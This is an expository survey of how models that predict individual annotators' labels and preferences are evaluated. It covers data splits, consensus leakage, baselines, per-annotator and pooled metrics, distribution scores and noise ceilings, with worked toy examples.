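# Evaluating how well models predict individual annotators' preferences

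## The task, the data and the ways of splitting it

Much of the data behind language models consists of human judgements. People read a comment and mark it as offensive or harmless, or they compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. Researchers call these people annotators, the thing they judge an item, and the judgement a label. Traditionally, researchers collected several labels per item and kept only the most common one, because they assumed that each item had a correct answer and that disagreement was noise. That assumption is a poor fit for questions of taste, morals or offence. Since about 2020, a growing number of researchers have kept each annotator's labels separate and built models that predict how a particular person would label an item. This approach is often called perspectivism.

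It is hard to tell whether such a model works, because its score can depend heavily on how the test data is chosen. Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, trained models on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others reply with a verdict on who was in the wrong. One model, which was given the annotator's identifier and the post's title, predicted 85% of verdicts correctly with one way of choosing the test data and 67% with another. Always answering with the most common verdict would have been correct about 70% of the time.

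### A table with most cells empty

Such data fits naturally into a table with one row per item and one column per annotator, where each cell holds the label that the annotator gave the item, if any. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) puts 46 English datasets into this form, after sampling the larger ones down to at most 10,000 texts and 500 annotators. By its count, fewer than 5% of the cells hold a label in 35 of the 46 datasets. Some tables are full, but they are small. In a hate-speech dataset about Brexit, for example, six annotators labelled all 784 texts. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses a much sparser sentiment dataset at its full size, in which 1,481 annotators gave 60,654 labels to 14,071 tweets, filling about 0.3% of the cells.

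The task is to predict a missing label from the text of an item x and the identity of an annotator a. The model estimates the probability of each possible label y, written P(y | x, a). *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the task up this way and treats each label as a separate training example, so the same text can occur five times with five annotators and conflicting labels.

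Researchers can check a prediction only where an annotator gave a label, so they hide some of the labels, train a model on the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden labels. The invented table here has six comments and four annotators, with 1 for "offensive", 0 for "not offensive" and a dash for a missing label. Real tables have a much larger share of labels missing.

| Item | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee |
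|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 3 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### A preference is also a label

A choice between two texts fits into the same table, where the row is the pair and the label records which text the annotator preferred. In one dataset that Deng and colleagues use, annotators judged which of two one-liners was funnier. For one pair, two people chose the first, one chose the second and two called it a tie. When the texts are answers from AI systems, the item is a prompt and two answers to it.

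Developers usually learn from such choices by way of a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, higher for better answers. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred; equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. An ordinary reward model has one r for everybody, so on a pair that divides five annotators three to two, it can match at most three of them. A personalised reward model has a separate r for each annotator, usually called a "user" in that literature.

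The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so if Dee likes every answer a little more than other people do, the extra amount cancels out. When annotators rate single texts, a model can predict their ratings much better just by learning who is strict and who is lenient. That doesn't help with preference data, where a personalised reward model has to learn which kinds of answers each person favours.

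The models are otherwise built in much the same way. Orlikowski and colleagues' language model predicts ratings of single texts, but it has the kind of output layer that current reward models use.

### Which cells to hide

The choice of hidden cells decides what the test is a test of. The main options, applied to the 17 labels in the small table, are these:

| Split | Test labels | Training labels | Practical question |
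|---|---|---|---|
| Item-held-out | All six labels on items 5 and 6 | The other 11 | How will known annotators judge new material? |
| Annotator-held-out | All five of Dee's labels | The other 12 | How will a newcomer judge material that others have already labelled? |
| Label-level | Five random cells, say Dee on 1 and 6, Cem on 2, Ben on 3, Ana on 5 | The other 12 | What would known annotators have said about known items that they skipped? |
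| Items and annotators both held out | Dee on 5 and 6 | Eight labels by the other three on items 1 to 4; seven go unused | How will a newcomer judge new material? |
| Few-shot adaptation | Dee on 5 and 6 | The same eight, then Dee's labels on 1, 3 and 4 to adjust the model; four go unused | How well does the model do once a newcomer has labelled a handful of items? |

Papers use different names for these splits. Orlikowski and colleagues call the split with new items an "instance split" and the one with new annotators an "annotator split". On the Reddit data, these are called the "situation" and "author" splits, and Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) call the label-level version the "verdict split" in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*.

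Testing on new annotators dates back to at least 2019. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) removed each of the five most productive annotators in turn from the training data and tested on that person's examples, and did the same with groups of five less productive annotators. These annotators had written the examples, whereas those in most later work only judge them, so the 2019 test measured whether a model had picked up a writer's habits.

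An annotator-held-out split usually tests models on items that also appear in the training data. For the offensiveness data of Orlikowski and colleagues, the training set under this split contained all 1,500 Reddit comments, and the test set consisted of new annotators' labels on 1,274 of them. A model could therefore score well from knowledge of the comments alone.

Holding out both items and annotators removes that possibility but requires discarding labels. If researchers set aside 30% of the items and 30% of the annotators, and the labels are spread evenly over the table, they train on 49% of the labels (0.7 × 0.7) and test on 9%. They must discard the remaining 42%, which pair a known item with a new annotator or a new item with a known annotator. In a dataset of 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 annotators, Plepi and colleagues could not separate both items and annotators without discarding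 verdicts, because shared posts linked all the annotators to one another. They judged that a smaller dataset would introduce another confound, so they reported the item-held-out and annotator-held-out results separately. This is a reasonable compromise if readers consider the two together.

Few-shot adaptation wastes less data, because it can use the newcomer's labels on the training items. It is probably also closest to how a personalised product would work, with a short questionnaire at the start. Its results mean little unless the number of labels from each newcomer is reported. The test items can again be new or known, and the table shows the strict version.

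### How a label-level split leaks the consensus

Suppose that five people have labelled every item and that researchers move 30% of all labels at random into the test set. For any test label, each of the four other labels on the same item is also in the test set with probability 0.3. The training data therefore contain at least one of those four labels with probability 1 − 0.3^4, or about 99%, and contain 2.8 of them on average. This leakage is smaller when items have fewer labels, and with only two per item the probability is 70%.

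Those other labels reveal much of the answer. If four of five people found an item offensive, predicting each person's label as the most common label among the other four is right for everyone except the dissenter. That gives 80% accuracy without using the text or any information about the person. A neural network can get a similar effect by memorising how people reacted to a text in its training data, even though it does not look the labels up.

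The Reddit results show how large this can be. The figures are percentages of verdicts that Plepi and colleagues' models predicted correctly:

| Model | Label-level | Annotator-held-out | Item-held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's identifier in the input | 85.1 | 84.3 | 66.7 |
| Average of the annotator's other comments | 86.1 | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Always the commonest verdict | 70 | 70 | 71 |

In the middle column, where all the test annotators were new, the identifier model's accuracy dropped by less than one point, even though the identifier of a person absent from training carries no information. Nearly all of the model's advantage over the constant answer must therefore come from the posts, which appeared in training with other people's verdicts. On new posts, all five models that Plepi and colleagues compared scored between 66.5% and 69.6%, below the constant answer.

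Part of that shortfall may come from the training method, which was meant to offset the uneven mix of verdicts and can reduce accuracy somewhat. On a score that gives both verdicts equal weight, the models got 53 to 56, slightly above the paper's baseline of 50. But the fall from about 85% is too large for the training method alone to explain.

These were small models by present standards. Three years later, Henderson and colleagues studied the forum again with a similar text encoder and richer information about the annotators. They found the same pattern, with scores of about 86% when labels were split at random, about 85% on new annotators, and 65% to 68% on new posts for most variants. Larger models may well do better on new posts, but they are also better at memorising, so there is no reason to expect the leak to shrink with size.

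A label-level split is suitable if the aim is to complete a table, for example to estimate what each annotator would have said about texts they didn't label. The other labels on those texts are then legitimate evidence. Lowmanstone and colleagues use the split this way. They shuffle all labels, test on 5% of them, and make sure that every text and every annotator has at least one label in training, which several of their 15 algorithms need in order to run. On some datasets, the best of the 15 was the one that simply predicts the average of a text's training labels, so the more elaborate models, including networks with more than 100 million parameters, added nothing to the consensus there.

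Lowmanstone and colleagues also found that the algorithms did worse on annotators who often disagree with others. When an annotator's level of disagreement was one standard deviation above average, the squared error was higher by about 2.5% of the squared rating range. The number of labels a person had contributed made no clear difference. The algorithms would show this pattern if they relied on the consensus, but dissenters may simply be harder to predict under any split.

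### What "majority vote" can mean

Papers in this literature often compare a model's score with that of a "majority vote", a term that covers several quite different predictors. It can mean always predicting the most frequent label in the whole training set, or always predicting each annotator's own most frequent label. Deng and colleagues report both of these baselines under the same name. The term can also mean a model that takes the text as input but is trained only on the majority label of each item.

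A fourth comparison is the text-only baseline, which trains on all the individual labels, like the annotator model, but without annotator identities. When five annotators split three to two on an item, the text-only baseline gets all five labels, while a model trained on majority labels gets only one, which doesn't show the disagreement. The two models differ most in the probabilities they assign, and so in scores such as cross-entropy that depend on them.

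On the small table, with items 5 and 6 as the test, the baselines come out as follows:

| Baseline | Learned from | Prediction for Dee on item 6 | Correct, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label overall | All 11 training labels | 0 (wrong) | 4 |
| Annotator's own most frequent label | That person's training labels | 1 (right) | 5 |
| Model trained on majority labels | Text and one label per item | Same as for everyone | At most 4 |
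| Text-only baseline | Text and all 11 training labels | Same as for everyone | At most 4 |

An annotator model that got five of the six right would beat three of these baselines but only tie with the fourth, which ignores the comments and predicts each annotator's usual label. That rule gets five right because Dee says "offensive" more often than not, and Ana and Cem never do.

The text-only baseline is the most important comparison, because it can be identical to the annotator model except that it lacks information about the person. A gain over it shows that this information helped, but not what the model learned from it. Comparing the model with a baseline that always predicts the annotator's own most frequent label is a useful second check on what it learned. Always predicting the most frequent label overall is the weakest baseline when labels are evenly mixed, but it can be hard to beat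 when one label is much more common than the others.

On the Reddit data, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Henderson and colleagues' best model for new posts received the five of the annotator's comments that most resembled the post, and it scored 71.4%. The same kind of model without any comments scored 67.0%, or 4.4 points lower. But about 70% of all verdicts went in the poster's favour, so the best model beat a constant answer by little more than one point.

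Constant baselines, which always predict the same answer, are much less informative for preference pairs. If the order of the two answers is random, always predicting "the first answer" is right about half the time, both overall and for nearly every individual, except people who habitually pick whatever comes first. The most important baseline for pairs is a good shared reward model, which is equivalent to the text-only baseline.

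### Heads and embeddings

A model that treats annotators differently needs some parameters specific to individual annotators. It usually starts with a shared encoder, a network that turns the text into a list of numbers, h. Each annotator can then have a separate output layer, or head, that turns h into a prediction for that annotator. A training label from Dee changes Dee's head and the shared encoder, but not Ana's head. Lowmanstone and colleagues include a variant in which every annotator has a small network between the shared encoder and a shared output layer.

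The other option is an annotator embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents one person. The model combines it with the representation of the text and uses a single output layer for all annotators. Deng et al. add the embedding at the input of the network, so later layers can relate it to the words. Plepi et al. and Orlikowski et al. write an identifier for the annotator into the text, which has much the same effect because the model learns during fine-tuning what to associate with that identifier.

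Neither a separate head nor an embedding helps predict the labels of someone who was absent from training. If Dee's labels are all in the test set, Dee's head would contain only its random starting values, and the table of embeddings would have no trained row for Dee. Developers can substitute the average of the known heads or embeddings, but then every new annotator gets the same prediction for a given text, as with a text-only model. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore expected no benefit from identifiers under their annotator split.

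A model can only improve its predictions for new annotators by using other information about them, such as a demographic profile, things they have written or a few of their own labels. Henderson and colleagues describe a system by Golazizian and colleagues (2024) that uses labels. It first learns the general pattern of a task, then estimates how a new annotator departs from that pattern from a small selection of their labels. Plepi and colleagues used annotators' written comments and got a modest improvement for new annotators, with 86.0% against 84.3% for the identifier alone. The posts in that test already had other people's verdicts in the training data.

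## What each score measures, on one small example

After choosing which labels to hide, researchers can score a model's predictions in two ways. They can compare each prediction with the label that a particular person gave, or they can compare the predicted spread of labels for each item, such as 75% "offensive" and 25% "not offensive", with the real spread among the annotators. The second method ignores who gave which label, so a model can predict every spread perfectly and still get half of the individual labels wrong.

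Suppose that Ana, Ben, Cem and Dee each label the same 100 new comments. Ana, Ben and Cem always agree, and label 50 comments offensive and 50 harmless. Dee always gives the opposite label, so the labels on every comment split 75/25. Three models predict the 400 labels. The majority predictor gives all four people the majority label of each comment. The informed predictor does the same for Ana, Ben and Cem but gives Dee the opposite label. The mistaken predictor treats Ana as the dissenter instead of Dee.

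| Model | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dee | Accuracy overall | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 100/0 |
| Informed predictor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75/25 |
| Mistaken predictor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 75/25 |

The last column comes from counting the predicted labels on each comment. The informed and mistaken predictors both predict a three-to-one split that matches the real spread exactly. A soft version of the majority predictor, which gives each person a 75% probability of choosing the majority label, also matches the spread. Its accuracy stays at 75% because the majority label is still its best guess for everyone. The informed, soft majority and mistaken predictors therefore all get a perfect result on any score that uses only the spreads, even though their accuracies are 100%, 75% and 50%.

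### Counting labels or counting people

Scores for individual labels raise the question of how much each person should count. If annotator a has n_a test labels and the model gets k_a of them right, then

pooled accuracy = Σ k_a / Σ n_a

annotator-averaged accuracy = (1/M) × Σ (k_a / n_a)

where the sums run over all M annotators. The two are equal when everybody has the same number of test labels, as in the example. Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cem label 300 comments each and Dee labels only 100. The majority predictor gets 900 of the 1,000 labels right, so its pooled accuracy is 90%, while its annotator-averaged accuracy is still 75%. Its predictions for Dee are as bad as before, but they now make up a smaller part of the total.

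Real datasets are often this uneven. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023) uses data in which five people judged whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premise. The most active annotator supplied 524 of the test labels and the least active supplied 68. A pooled score would weight them at 34% and 4%, whereas an annotator average weights each at 20%. Heinisch and colleagues chose the average because it better reflects how well a model represents each annotator, and because the separate scores show how much performance varies between people.

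Their score was macro-F1, which many papers prefer to accuracy when some labels are rare. For a single label c, such as "offensive",

F1(c) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the model correctly predicts c, FP the number of times it predicts c wrongly, and FN the number of times it misses c. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels. If someone finds 90% of comments harmless, a model that always predicts "harmless" has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of only 0.47, because F1 is 0.95 for "harmless" and 0 for "offensive". To get macro-F1 per annotator, researchers calculate it separately for each person and then average over people.

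Macro-F1 can be unstable when a person has few test labels. Suppose all 20 of someone's test labels are "harmless" and the model gets 19 right. F1 is then 0.97 for "harmless" and 0 for "offensive", so macro-F1 is 0.49 despite 95% accuracy. If the model gets all 20 right, the formula gives 0/0 for "offensive", and researchers have to decide whether to leave that label out or assign it a value. Papers should report this choice, since it can change the score of an annotator with few labels by 0.5.

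The choice between pooling and averaging can also change which model comes out ahead. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, reported macro-F1 both ways for a model trained on majority labels, a model with one head per annotator and their own model with annotator embeddings:

| Dataset | Averaging | Majority labels | One head each | Embeddings |
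|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | By annotator | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Offensive tweets | Pooled | 72.0 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| Irony | By annotator | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Irony | Pooled | 60.2 | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Toxic tweets | By annotator | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Toxic tweets | Pooled | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.0 |

On all three datasets, the model with separate heads beats the majority-label model on the pooled score but falls behind it on the annotator average. The shortfall is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs only on the offensive tweets. That dataset has 819 annotators who gave 60 labels each on average, with a standard deviation of 131, so a small number of people gave a large share of the labels. Mokhberian and colleagues attribute the shortfall to heads that had too few labels to learn from. The gap in accuracy between the quarter of annotators with the fewest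 labels and everyone else was 0.14 for the separate heads, 0.06 for the embeddings and 0.03 for the majority-label model.

They chose the annotator average as their main score to protect minority views that aggregation tends to hide, and they argued that a pooled score lets prolific annotators outweigh the others. The annotator average seems right for a product that should work for each of its users. A pooled score is more appropriate for filling in a particular dataset's missing labels, where every label matters equally.

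Two models with the same average score across annotators can still differ in how well they predict each one. Heinisch and colleagues compared a model that shares one text encoder among annotators with one that gives each annotator a separate encoder, on a task where all five annotators had labelled every text. Both models had an average macro-F1 of 57.8, but scores for individual annotators ranged from 54.0 to 62.7 with the shared encoder and from 52.1 to 67.5 with separate encoders.

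A model can even get a high annotator average without distinguishing between people. In the same experiments, the model with the shared encoder gave nearly the same label to everyone on each item, but it scored 66.0 on the validity of conclusions, compared with 47.6 for the model trained on majority labels. Most of that gain must have come from something other than modeling individuals, perhaps from training on all the labels instead of one per item. A text-only baseline would have settled this, but the five main models in the comparison did not include one.

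Researchers can recalculate any of these averages later if they have the prediction for each annotator and item. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio (2025) had no such predictions for the annotator embeddings model of Deng and colleagues, so in *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* they could compare it with their own model only on pooled scores.

### Comparing spreads

For scores that compare spreads, let q(c) be the share of an item's annotators who chose label c and p(c) the share that the model predicts. Researchers compute one of the following for each item and average it over the items:

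cross-entropy = −Σ q(c) × ln p(c)

Manhattan distance = Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Wasserstein distance = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The formula for the Wasserstein distance applies to ordered labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5. P(k) and Q(k) are the predicted and real shares of people who gave a rating of k or lower. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If everyone gives an item a 1, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction that everyone gives it a 2, and 4 for a prediction that everyone gives it a 5. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases because it ignores the order of the labels.

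These are the scores for several predictions when the real spread is 75/25, with the two labels one step apart:

| Predicted spread | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.612 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 90/10 | 0.655 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With two labels, the Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance. If annotators split 75/25, both distances give predictions of 60/40 and 90/10 the same error, and likewise 50/50 and 100/0. Cross-entropy penalises the overconfident 90/10 more heavily than 60/40, and it is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a label that someone chose. The soft Brier score, for which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) gives a formula, squares the differences instead of taking their absolute values, so a few large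 errors count for more than many small ones. The organisers of a recent shared task replaced cross-entropy with the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances because of what *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) calls cross-entropy's counterintuitive properties.

Model rankings can therefore depend on the score. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) uses several scores for this reason. It warns that on items that divide people roughly in half, a model that always predicts about 50% does well on both cross-entropy and the Manhattan distance without having learned anything about the text. To catch this, the paper also checks whether the model is most uncertain on the items where annotators disagree most.

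Mokhberian and colleagues use a similar check for models that predict individual labels. They calculate the share of annotators who disagree with the majority on each item, once from the real labels and once from the predicted ones, and report the correlation between the two. This shows whether the model identifies which items are contested, but not whether it identifies who dissents. If some comments in the example divided the group and others didn't, a model that always swapped Ana's and Dee's labels could still get a perfect correlation.

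The term "cross-entropy" is also ambiguous. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) distinguishes a soft version, which uses the spread of labels, from a hard version, which uses only one label per item. If that label is the majority's, the hard version is −ln p(majority label). It is 0.288 for a prediction of 75/25 and 0 for a prediction of 100/0, so it rewards the model for giving Dee's label no probability. In a third version, the model gives each annotator a separate probability, and the score is the average of −ln P(y | x, a) over the individual labels. The three models in the example get different scores under this version. If the informed and the mistaken predictor put 99% on each of their predicted labels, they score 0.01 and 2.31, while the soft majority predictor scores 0.56.

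*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection to scores for spreads. A platform must either remove a comment or keep it, whatever the spread, so a model that reproduces every spread exactly may score perfectly and still lead to decisions that many users reject. A personalised system can give different people different answers, but it needs to know who would object, which the spread doesn't show.

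### What knowing the annotator can add

Even a perfect prediction of the spread has a cross-entropy of 0.562 in the table. To see where that number comes from, add and subtract Σ q(c) × ln q(c) in the formula:

−Σ q(c) × ln p(c) = −Σ q(c) × ln q(c) + Σ q(c) × ln (q(c) / p(c))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the spread, a measure of how divided the annotators are. It doesn't depend on the model. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the spread. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the prediction is exactly right. The entropy is therefore a floor, and for a 75/25 spread it is

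0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A cross-entropy of 0.6 would be very good on these comments. On comments that everybody agrees about, where the floor is 0, it would mean that the model gives the right label a probability of only about 55%. Comparing raw cross-entropies between datasets is thus misleading unless one first subtracts the entropy.

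The floor applies to models that make the same prediction for everyone. A text-only model cannot do better than to predict the true spread for each item, which costs H(Y|X) on average, the uncertainty about a label Y that remains when one knows the item X. A model that also knows the annotator A can at best predict that person's own probabilities, which costs H(Y|X,A). The most that knowledge of the annotator can add is the difference:

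possible gain = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,A)

In the example, the comment and the person together determine the label, so H(Y|X,A) is 0 and the possible gain is the full 0.562 nats. If instead a random one of the four people dissents on each comment, the spreads are still 75/25, but everyone has the same 25% chance of dissenting, so knowing who is answering doesn't help. H(Y|X,A) is then also 0.562 nats, and the possible gain is zero. You can't distinguish these two cases from spreads alone, however many items there are.

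The possible gain is also small when people mostly agree, because H(Y|X) is already small. Ignatev and colleagues give a related reason why models of individual annotators sometimes perform worse than a model trained on majority labels. Most annotators agree on a large share of the items in existing datasets, and on those items the simpler model has an easier problem to solve.

A model's log loss can improve without its accuracy improving. Suppose that one annotator agrees with the usual verdict on 95% of comments and another on 55%, with equally many labels from each. A shared model predicts 75% agreement for both, which gives an average log loss of 0.562 nats. A model that uses each person's own rate has a loss of 0.443 nats, an improvement of 0.119. Accuracy stays at 75% because the usual verdict is still the best guess for both people. The more accurate probabilities are useful if the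 system will act on its confidence, for example by asking the second person before hiding a comment.

Real models capture only part of the possible gain, and how much they capture depends on the form of the information they get about the person. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares several forms and reports that plain-language descriptions of a person's values contained more usable information than demographic data. Descriptions that language models wrote from examples of a person's ratings kept at least 70% of the usable information in those examples.

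### The role of chance in one person's score

A score for a single person usually rests on few labels. If a model has an accuracy of 63% on someone's 15 test pairs, the standard error is

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 15) = 0.125

or about 12 points. An approximate 95% interval runs from 39% to 87%, which includes both guessing and excellent performance. One pair more or less moves the score by almost 7 points.

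This is a realistic number of labels. Annotators of the offensive tweets in the table above gave 60 labels each on average. Ignatev and colleagues, who follow the same splitting procedure, put a quarter of the items into the test set, so the average annotator would have about 15 test labels. Since a few people had hundreds of labels, many must have had fewer than 15 in the test set.

Differences between people's scores can therefore be due to chance. Suppose a model has the same 63% chance of being right for each of 100 people, with 15 pairs per person. By luck alone, about one person will have a score of 14 or 15 out of 15, and about two will have 5 or fewer. In a chart of these results, the model would seem to work very well for some people and badly for others. Before concluding that it does, researchers should check that the standard deviation of the scores is larger than the 12 points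 expected from chance.

The average over people is much more reliable, with a standard error of about 1.2 points for 100 people if the errors are independent. Comparisons between two models are even more precise if both predict the same pairs, because the pairs on which they give the same answer cancel out. But when several people label the same item, the errors are not fully independent, since a misleading text tends to cause wrong predictions for most of them. Ten thousand labels on 2,000 texts therefore give a less precise average than ten thousand labels on different texts, and a standard error calculated as if the errors were independent is too small.

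### Ceilings from inconsistent answers

Even with unlimited test data, no model could predict every label, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label for an item as the one the person would give most often if asked many times. Let f be the probability that a given answer differs from it. If the label is binary and the two answers are independent, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of the answers is flipped, which happens with probability

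r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Someone who repeats their label 80% of the time has r = 0.2, which gives f = 0.113. A model that always predicts the person's primary label would be right 88.7% of the time, which is the ceiling. The ceiling is higher than 80% because the repeat rate compares two noisy answers with each other, while the model's prediction is compared with only one.

This calculation assumes that all items are equally hard for the person. If they answer at random on 40% of the items and always give the same answer on the rest, they also repeat themselves 80% of the time, but the ceiling is only 80%. The formula thus gives the highest possible ceiling for a given rate of repetition. Memory can raise the estimated ceiling further, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent and so seem more predictable than they are.

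Choices between AI answers can be considerably less stable than that. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Under the formula, 68% consistency gives a ceiling of 80%. A reward model with 63% accuracy on such pairs would have covered 13 of the 30 points between guessing and the ceiling. These figures are rough, since the 68% rate has a standard error of about 5 points, and people could also answer "about the same", which the binary formula doesn't cover. Because the slight preferences were so inconsistent, the study tests its models only on the strong ones. This gives cleaner labels, but the resulting accuracy applies only to strong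 preferences.

Gordon and colleagues used repeated labels to correct test scores. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments. Four to ten people labelled each comment as toxic or not, and in about 100,000 cases someone labelled the same comment again. They grouped the comments by how much annotators disagreed, estimated f for each group and removed the expected share of flipped answers. For a comment that six of ten people called toxic, f was 0.176, and their formula puts the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" at about 65% instead of 60%. They then drew a new test set from the corrected spreads of labels.

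Gordon and colleagues used this test set to evaluate an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label. It found only 49% of the individual "toxic" labels, and 77% of its "toxic" verdicts matched the individual labels. Its ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, was 0.734, where 0.5 is chance. A neural network of a kind popular in a public competition on these data scored 0.973 against the majority labels but 0.726 on the new test set. They treat the ideal classifier's scores as the best that any classifier could get. This is correct for accuracy as long as the classifier gives everybody the same answer. It isn't quite correct for ROC AUC, because a classifier that ranks comments by the share of people who find them toxic could do better than one that only outputs yes or no.

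A personalised model has a higher ceiling, which we can roughly estimate from figures in the same paper. On a dataset in which people rated web pages for adult content, the majority label matched 79.1% of individual labels. Repeated labels put f at 5.4% on average, so a model with perfect knowledge of each person could reach about 95%, some 15 points more than the majority label. But Gordon and colleagues also estimated f without repeated labels, using a method from recommender systems that predicts each person's labels from those of similar people, and got 22.6%. The ceiling would then be 77%, which is lower than what the majority label already achieves, so there seems to be no good substitute for repeated labels when estimating the ceiling.

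The correction for repeated labels is only partial. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, using each person's most common answer as a stand-in for the primary label. The correction brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the value based on those answers. The method also gives a model no credit for a label that the person would have accepted but chooses less often, so a deployed system can look worse than its users would find it.

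A model can predict individual annotators' labels more accurately than the annotators agree with each other, so agreement between annotators isn't a ceiling on accuracy, though some papers informally use it as one. In the four-annotator example, only three of the six pairs agree on each comment, so the average agreement is 50%. The majority predictor is right 75% of the time, and the informed predictor is always right.

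For text-only models, the correct floor on the error rate for each item is 1 − max q(c), the share of people who disagree with the most common label. In the example it is 25%, provided that q is the true spread in the population the annotators come from. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows how hard this is to estimate from a few labels per item. Suppose the true spread is 75/25 and three random people label each item. They will all agree 44% of the time, which makes the item look uncontroversial. On average, the estimated floor is 18.75% instead of 25%, and the estimated entropy is 0.358 nats instead of 0.562. Both underestimates make a model seem to have more room for improvement than it does.

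Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a dataset of texts each labeled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators. He split each item's annotators into two groups, estimated the floor (the unavoidable error) from one group's labels and tested the classifier on the other's, so that the estimate would not be fitted to chance variation in the test labels. With the emotions merged into seven classes, a standard classifier was wrong on 38.8% of labels. Depending on the estimation method, the floor made up between 38% and 103% of this error. A share above 100% is impossible, so the method that produced it must overestimate the floor. The only claim that held up in all his checks was that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. In a simulation with a true floor of 26.1% and three labels per item, simple counting underestimated the floor by 7.2 points and a common correction overestimated it by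 6.4 points. With five labels per item, they were still off by about 4 points in the same directions.

Some of the apparent disagreement in such data comes from careless labeling. When Inoshita removed the estimated noise, his lowest estimate of the floor fell from 20.6% to 13.9% for irony and from 17.3% to 13.7% for offensiveness. But with so few labels per item, he could not fully separate the effect of removing noise from small-sample bias.

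All of these floors apply to models that see only the text. A model that also receives information about the annotator can go below them. In the example, the informed predictor makes no errors, although the text-only floor is 25%. The floor for such a model depends on how consistently each person answers, which cannot be determined from spreads.

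## One output per annotator against the majority vote: Davani and colleagues, 2022

A developer with several labels per item can merge them by majority vote and train a model on the result, or train a model on every annotator's labels and take the majority vote of its predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran compared the two approaches on seven tasks in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021; journal version 2022) and found that voting after training did as well or better. They reasoned that merging makes labels inconsistent. If one group of three annotators finds a phrase hateful and another group doesn't, and each group labels a different post containing it, the posts get opposite labels even if every annotator was consistent. Many later studies compare their models with the one trained on every annotator's labels.

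### Two datasets and four models

The Gab Hate Corpus consists of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labeled posts as hate speech or not, giving 86,529 labels. That is an average of 3.13 per post and fills about 17% of the post-by-annotator table. The other dataset is the part of GoEmotions that covers six basic emotions, each treated as a separate yes-or-no task. It has 54,263 Reddit comments and 194,412 labels from 82 annotators.

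All the models start from BERT-base, a text encoder that was standard at the time and is small by present standards.

The majority-label model has one output layer on top of the encoder and learns the majority label of each post. The ensemble consists of 18 complete copies of BERT, each trained only on one annotator's labels. The multi-label model has a single encoder and an output layer that gives 18 probabilities of "hate", one per annotator. Each post is missing most of the 18 labels, so training counts only the errors on labels that exist. The multi-task model also has a single encoder but gives each annotator a separate head, which divides the probability between "hate" and "not hate". Training adds up the errors of the heads whose annotators labelled the post.

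As described, the multi-label and multi-task models can make exactly the same predictions, because with two labels only the difference between a head's two scores matters. Any difference in their performance must therefore come from training. Both took about 22 minutes to train on 80% of the posts, compared with 20.5 minutes for the majority-label model and 158 for the ensemble.

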